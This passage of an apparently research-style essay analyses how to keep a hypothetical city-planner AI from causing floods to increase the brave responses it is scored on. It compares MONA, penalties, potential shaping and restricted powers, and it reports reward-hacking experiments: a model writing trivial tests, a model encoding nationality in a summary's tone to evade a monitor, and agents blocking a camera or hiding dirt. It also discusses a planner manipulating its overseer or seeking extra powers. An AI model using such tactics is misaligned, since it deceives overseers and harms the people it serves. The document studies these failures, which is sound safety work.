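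The combined score also has a drawback, because it rewards training as if the walls had never been strengthened. Once the planner has strengthened them, training adds only 0.4 real responses on average, but the score still gives it 2 points. The planner would therefore buy a course that costs 1 point. The city might accept this as insurance against the walls failing, but if it doesn't want that insurance, the money would be better spent elsewhere.

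### An incentive in one direction

By design, the penalty restores a control incentive on hardship. It adds an arrow from H to U, which creates the path D → H → U. At c = 0.05 the best action is "prevent and support", with a score of 6.9. If we return hardship to its level under inaction, the score falls to 6.5, so 0.4 points depend on the planner's effect on hardship.

The graph cannot distinguish this incentive from one that favours floods, and Everitt and colleagues leave measuring an agent's degree of influence to future work. The formula for the score does distinguish them, because actual hardship appears in it only once, in the term that subtracts c for each person in trouble. An additional hardship therefore always lowers the score, whereas under the raw count with a penalty it could raise it. Combining baseline credit with a penalty makes sense for hardship because hardship is only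 partly subtle. The city knows that less hardship is better, so it can reward that direction, as nobody could with political beliefs, and it does not have to decide how much courage would make up for a flood.

An incentive to reduce hardship can still lead the planner to interfere in people's lives. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) studied a version of this problem in a method that discourages side effects by rewarding an agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable. That reward also gives the agent a reason to stop other agents from taking irreversible actions. To prevent this, they introduced a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, and ignored any future task that would not have been achievable under it. They proved that this removes the incentive to interfere when the environment has no randomness, and tested it in small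 simulated worlds.

The city could use a similar filter and penalize the planner only for hardship that would not have happened by default. "Support" and "prevent and support" would then both score 7, and "cause and support" would score 8 − 30c, so causing floods would score worse than the other two policies at any penalty above about 0.033. The planner would also have no reason to stop people who were going to climb a mountain anyway. But it would have no reason to repair the walls either, and the city would again have to estimate what would have happened to each resident by default. It seems better to penalize all the hardship people suffer, except in challenges they have freely chosen, as long as the city can protect their consent from the planner's influence.

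### What the measure of hardship has to do

The penalty for hardship is easier to measure than the credit for responses because it depends on events that really happen. The city can count flooded homes, but it has to estimate how people would have responded in a flood that never came. The count still has to be fairly complete. If c is 0.05 and the city's records miss half of the people in trouble, the effective penalty is 0.025, just under the threshold. "Cause and support" then scores 7 and "prevent and support" scores 6.95, so the planner neglects the walls again.

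The planner must not be able to influence the records either. If it ran the office where residents report damage, it could lower the recorded hardship by shortening the opening hours. The records must also cover more than floods. A planner that pays for flooded homes but not for cold ones could save money by turning down the heating in public housing, and the score would not reflect the harm.

Counting too much as hardship causes the opposite problem. Lindner and colleagues point out that a penalty on side effects needs a measure that separates harmful changes from neutral and good ones. If everything an agent does disturbs the measure a little, a strong penalty stops it from acting at all, and a weak one fails to prevent serious harm. Suppose the training course leaves 30 residents tired for a day and the city counts each case as a hardship. The course is worth 2 points but now incurs a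 penalty of 30c, so the planner cancels it if c is above about 0.067. Weighting hardships by severity would help, especially with small ones, since training causes many of them.

Timing may be the hardest part. Walls that the planner neglects this year may not fail for three years, but the saving appears in this year's budget. If only a tenth of the extra hardship arrives before the city closes the accounts, the penalty has to exceed about 0.26 to deter the neglect, ten times the original threshold. The city could wait longer before scoring the planner, or it could have engineers inspect the walls and penalize the planner immediately for the floods they expect. Inspection is quicker, but it replaces a count of flooded homes with a forecast, so the engineers would have to be independent of the planner.

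## Can the incentive be removed without estimating what would have happened?

If the city credits responses at baseline hardship, it must estimate how residents would have behaved in floods that never reached them. Four other designs avoid that estimate. The planner could look only one step ahead, earn points only for changes in people's condition, lose its influence over hardship, or act compassionately itself instead of maximizing the amount of compassion. For each design, we can check whether a path still runs from the planner's decision through hardship to its reward.

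### Looking one step ahead

Wrecking the flood defences pays because the brave responses come later. *MONA* describes a training method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", that leaves later rewards out of the agent's objective. In state s, the agent chooses the action a with the highest value of

r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a),

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the future.

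Suppose the planner decides about the walls in spring and about training in autumn, just before the floods. All the responses then come in autumn.

| Spring decision | Immediate reward in spring | Responses in autumn, with training |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the walls alone | 0 | 7 |
| Repair them | 0 | 1.4 |
| Wreck them | 0 | 28 |

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent wrecks the walls for the 28 points. A MONA agent gets no immediate reward for any of the three decisions, so the overseer's approval determines what it does. If the overseer prefers repairs, the planner repairs the walls. In autumn it still trains the residents, because training adds 0.4 responses on average even when the walls are sound.

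Theorem 3.1 of *MONA* states the general result, and its proof uses the path criterion of Everitt and colleagues. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action a_i reaches every later reward r_j through a chain of states:

a_i → s_i → s_(i+1) → … → s_j → r_j.

So there can be a control incentive on all of those states and rewards. Under MONA, the later rewards are not utility nodes for a_i and have no utility nodes downstream. The only remaining paths run through the current state s_i to the immediate reward and the approval. For the planner, the path from the spring decision through the autumn floods no longer leads to anything in its objective.

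This protection depends on the length of a step. If the city treats the whole year as one step, "cause and support" scores 28 again. Even with two steps, the planner has a reason to leave hardship in place in autumn. Sending out pumps that cut the number of residents in trouble from 10 to 2 would lose it 5.6 points in that same step, so it would keep the pumps in the depot unless the overseer's approval outweighed the loss. *MONA* recommends steps too short for the agent to do unacceptable harm in one step, and says that this may be a severe restriction for very capable systems.

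A short-sighted planner can also cause a flood by accident. If neglecting the walls saves 1 point of maintenance in spring, it will neglect them unless the overseer deducts more than 1 point for doing so. It then collects the 28 responses in autumn. *MONA* gives this as a reason the method cannot guarantee good behaviour, although it considers such accidents much less dangerous than a deliberate search for such outcomes.

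### What the experiments found

*MONA* tested the method in three settings built so that an agent could cheat over several steps. In the first, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model graded the tests for correctness but not for how much they covered. After about 500 training steps with the ordinary method, the model typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, for example, it tested only a list that was already sorted, and its program returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

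The second setting is closer to the planner's case, because the first step prepares the second. A model summarized a loan application, then accepted or rejected the loan using only its own summary. It earned 1 point for a decision that matched the data and lost 1 otherwise. The applicant's nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most

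0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summary. The ordinary model still scored above 0.4 by encoding nationality in the summary's tone. The MONA model scored about 0.4. When the researchers switched the nationality on each application and changed nothing else, the ordinary model's score fell sharply and the MONA model's did not.

The third setting was a small grid where an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, but the agent could cheat by blocking the camera and scoring with both boxes. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from the original researchers' released data. The ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time and did the intended task 7.7% of the time. The MONA agent never cheated and did the intended task 99.9% of the time.

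These results support the theorem's prediction that agents stop preparing for rewards they do not count. The researchers also started one agent from a policy that always cheated, and MONA trained it to stop, so the method can remove cheating as well as prevent it. But all three settings are artificial, and the method does not prevent cheating that takes only one step. In the programming task, as *MONA* points out, the model could still write code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer without solving the problem.

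### What the overseer approves of

The city's overseer has to judge the spring decision without using the autumn results. In the loan setting, the researchers tried basing approval on results by giving each summary to a fixed copy of the model and scoring the copy's decision. The cheating came back because the agent learned to write summaries whose tone influenced that decision. The overseer would repeat this mistake by letting a standard autumn planner take over after each spring decision and approving whatever led to the greatest number of brave responses, since wrecking the walls would then earn an approval of 28.

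A theorem in *MONA* covers the extreme case in which the approval equals the reward that the best policy would go on to collect. The MONA agent then chooses a policy that is also best over the full horizon. The paper presents this as an advantage, since it shows that short-sighted training need not reduce performance. The same result is a problem for the city, because a perfectly accurate overseer who cared only about the raw count would approve of wrecking the walls.

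Delegation can introduce the same problem without the overseer noticing. *MONA* considers an overseer who consults a prediction market, where traders might foresee that a summary will earn a high reward but not mention that it will do so by cheating. If the city asked traders to forecast the number of brave responses, they would forecast 28 for wrecked walls, and the overseer might pass that figure on without asking what explained it.

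So the method works only if the overseer dislikes hardship for reasons that the raw count leaves out. In the grid experiment, the researchers calculated the approval from a policy that already did the task as intended. Heath replaced this ideal approval with classifiers that had to learn which behaviour was intended. With the best of the calibrated versions, the agent never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and attributes the failures to too little training. We therefore can't tell from this result whether a learned overseer would stay safe once the agent became competent.

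The planner also keeps a control incentive on the approval. It could gain by persuading the overseer that a flood would build character, which many people already believe.

### Scoring only the change in a person's condition

Suppose the city rates each resident's condition from 0 to 10. A flood takes someone from 8 to 3, and with help they return to 8. If the planner earned points only for improvements, each flood followed by a recovery would bring it 5 points, and it could repeat the cycle every year. If it also lost points when people's condition got worse, the cycle would bring

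(3 − 8) + (8 − 3) = 0.

The mathematics comes from work on giving learning systems extra rewards to guide them. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged. They showed that it is safe to add the difference in a "potential" φ between one state and the next:

F = γ · φ(s′) − φ(s).

Here s is the old state, s′ is the new one, φ is any function of the state, and γ is the discount factor, which reduces the value of later rewards. Without discounting, γ is 1, and every intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Over T steps only the ends remain:

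φ(s_T) − φ(s_0).

Extra rewards that are not differences in a potential can change which behavior is best. For instance, a learning system that earned points for progress on a simulated bicycle learned to ride in loops and collect the points forever. Ng and colleagues trace several known failures of this kind to such rewards.

If the city makes this difference the planner's whole score, the planner gains nothing by hurting people and then helping them recover. Its decisions still affect the score through hardship, but only where hardship has lasting effects. The planner gains by preventing floods if they leave lasting injuries, but it gains by causing them if hardship builds character and the city counts character as part of a person's condition. Suffering with no lasting effect doesn't change the score, so a year with a March flood that everyone has recovered from by December scores the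 same as a year without one.

A score that depends only on residents' condition at the start and end of the year also removes the credit for courage. A resident who rescued a neighbour from the flood in March and a resident the flood never reached can end the year in the same condition. The rescue was good because of what the rescuer went through and how they responded, and the score leaves this out. The city could still reward training that made people more ready to respond well, since readiness is part of a person's condition. It would then be rewarding dispositions instead of responses, and would need a way to measure those dispositions.

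A designer might try to restore the credit by adding a record of the past to the state, with φ as the number of good responses residents have made so far. Each year's change in φ is then the raw count of good responses made that year, and "cause and support" scores 28. The city therefore has to choose between a potential that ignores past responses and one that brings the old incentive back.

Adding the change in condition to the raw count does not help either. If everyone has recovered by the end of the accounting period, the extra term is the same for every action, so wrecking the walls still scores 21 points more than training alone. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) gives a small demonstration that such terms do not repair a bad objective. A simulated cleaning robot could carry dirt to a bin or hide it under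 a rug, and its sensor could not distinguish the two. Osei rewarded the robot for each increase in the number of clean-looking squares and added a potential that drew it towards the dirt. The robot hid two pieces of dirt and delivered none to the bin.

Osei then charged the robot for hiding dirt and for picking it up without delivering it. It stopped hiding dirt and delivered two of the four pieces. In this world, the charges match the false credit exactly:

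apparent cleaning = real cleaning + penalized acts.

For the planner, the corresponding sum is 28 = 7 + 21, where the 21 are responses to hardship the planner caused. Osei could penalize false credit because each instance was an act anyone could see. To penalize the 21 responses, the city would have to know which residents would have stayed dry if the planner had done nothing, so it would need the estimate it was trying to avoid.

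### Taking away the planner's influence

When a national agency owned the flood defences, the graph had no arrow from D to H, and the planner could score only by training people. This arrangement also removes the need to estimate what would have happened, because the planner can't affect hardship, so the hardship that occurs is the baseline hardship. The city can count the actual responses, 7 on average.

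*MONA* reviews restricting a system's actions as one of the alternatives to its own method. For example, a system that manages a data centre's workload can be limited to a safe range of settings and allowed to choose any setting within it. This works when engineers know which actions are dangerous and there are few ways to bring about any given result. In most real-world situations there are many ways, and it is hard to find them all.

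A planner that can only book training courses resembles the data centre case, but the resemblance ends if it also sets the budgets for housing, transport and heating, because each of these affects how many people suffer pain, loss or danger. Suppose the city gives the planner 30 powers, and each has an independent 5% chance of affecting hardship in a way nobody has noticed. The chance that none of them does is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. A thorough audit would lower the 5%, but a capable planner searches for the routes the audit missed.

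Some routes run through other people. If the flood agency reads the planner's reports, the planner can recommend cuts to maintenance:

D → report → agency → H → V → U.

If the agency follows the advice and hardship rises to 15%, the planner's score rises from 7 to 10.5. A planner that could apply for new responsibilities would have an even stronger incentive to do so, since full control over hardship would add 63 points to its score. The city would also have to block these routes by keeping the planner's advice from the agency and fixing the planner's powers in advance.

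The help itself can also affect how much hardship people face. In Easton, the course that made people bolder raised the number of good responses by 16, and 14.4 of these came from the extra hardship that bold people took on. If training changes what people choose to face, dividing responsibilities cannot stop the planner from influencing hardship. The city could forbid such courses, but some of them may be the best ones.

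Removing the planner's influence over hardship also prevents it from reducing hardship. This matters little if the agency is competent and has its own reasons to protect people from flooding. It matters more in a city where only the planner would have detected a broken wall. For a system with narrow duties, this is still the simplest of the four designs, and the city can check it by looking at what the system is able to do.

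### Acting on a value instead of maximizing it

The last design changes what the planner does with compassion. Philosophers distinguish promoting a value, which means acting so that there is as much of it as possible, from honouring it, which means living up to it in one's own conduct. Pettit (2000), in *Non-Consequentialism and Universalizability*, illustrates the difference with one pacifist who refuses to be violent even if this leads to more violence overall, and another who would fight a war to end all wars. The two kinds of pacifist often agree in practice, as the Quakers and Bertrand Russell did in opposing the First World War, but they can disagree, as the Quakers and Russell did over the Second.

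A planner that promotes compassion floods the streets, because people show more compassion in a flooded city. If it instead honours compassion, it treats residents as a compassionate official would and repairs the flood walls, even though fewer people will then have anyone to comfort.

*Is instrumental convergence a thing for virtue driven agents* (MacDermott, 2025) asks whether AI systems motivated by virtues would still seek power, as systems that pursue outcomes are likely to. MacDermott imagines an agent that often chooses actions for their results, but does so in an inner loop that serves an outer loop concerned with being virtuous. One commenter objected that more power would let an AI behave more virtuously. Another replied that the agent would take the virtuous action rather than optimize for virtue. The first then asked how an agent could take virtuous actions without optimizing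 for taking them.

Scoring the planner's own conduct instead of the residents' virtue does not by itself remove the incentive. If the city gave the planner one point for every resident it comforts, the planner would wreck the walls, because 40 flooded residents offer more chances to be kind than 10. If the city instead gave it one point for every monthly decision that a compassionate official would have made, the planner could earn at most 12 points a year, with or without floods. Wrecking the walls would lose a point and create no chances to earn more, and a month in which nobody needs help could still earn its point.

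In the second score, each point depends on the decision and on what the planner knew when it made the decision:

```
information → D      information → U      D → U
```

Later changes in hardship don't affect that point, so for a single decision no causal path runs through hardship. The planner still responds to hardship it learns about, as a compassionate official should.

Another commenter on MacDermott's post described this structure with a rule that sets one variable, y, to a function of another, f(x). It is difficult to get the same behaviour by telling an agent to minimize the gap between f(x) and y, because the agent might change x. Suppose 20 carers are under contract and 10 residents are in trouble. Under the rule "one carer for each person in trouble", a planner sends 10 carers. If it were told to minimize the gap between carers and need, it could instead flood the homes of another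 10 residents, if that were cheaper than cancelling contracts.

Adding up the points over a year can bring the problem back. Suppose money is short, and the planner expects to fail in two months because it can't afford to help. If it neglects the walls in January and saves enough to do well in the other eleven months, it earns 11 points instead of 10. Pettit notes that honouring a value can mean trying to live up to it across a whole life or, more strictly, living up to it at each moment, even if this means doing so less often later. Only the stricter version keeps the planner from neglecting the walls now so that it can help more often later. That version amounts to MONA with a horizon of one step and an overseer who approves of compassionate decisions.

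Pettit also describes an argument that leads from honouring values back to promoting them. If I think an act is right because it is compassionate, I should think it right for anyone in the same position, and that gives me a reason to want everyone to act that way. But sometimes the best way to get others to be compassionate is to be cruel myself. Pettit thinks people who believe in honouring values can avoid this conclusion only by treating "right" as relative to the agent, so that the rightness of my act gives me, but not you, a reason to prefer it. The planner's objective would likewise have to concern the planner's own conduct. If it concerned compassionate conduct in general, the planner could have reason to commit one act of sabotage to get others to act compassionately.

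It is less clear how to build such a planner. In the discussion of MacDermott's post, one commenter argued that maximization is a general recipe for turning intelligence into outcomes, but nobody has one for turning it into virtuous action. Programmers can write a separate rule for each situation, but the work grows with the number of situations. Another commenter replied that virtue in Aristotle's sense already includes practical wisdom, which involves predicting what actions will lead to. The first accepted that a virtuous procedure could contain predictions, but still wanted to know how it would choose.

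A related difficulty arises if the outer loop decides that kindness requires comforting flooded residents and gives the inner loop the task "comfort as many as possible". The inner loop would then cause a flood so that it had more residents to comfort. The task "find dry beds for these ten people tonight" is much safer because it names the people and has an end. One commenter thought that most of the difficulty was keeping an outcome-driven part in the service of the rest, and expected some of its tasks to be hard and open-ended anyway.

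Training on approval for each decision might remove the need to write the rules by hand, if overseers can recognize a compassionate decision. Even then, *MONA* warns that short-sighted training removes only the incentive that training itself creates. A system that has acquired other goals may still pursue them over many steps.

This planner would probably train residents, because a compassionate official would want them to cope. But its score no longer includes their responses, so it can't calculate the value of raising their chance of responding well from 0.5 to 0.7. If the city can afford the training or a clinic but not both, the overseer has to decide which a compassionate official would choose.
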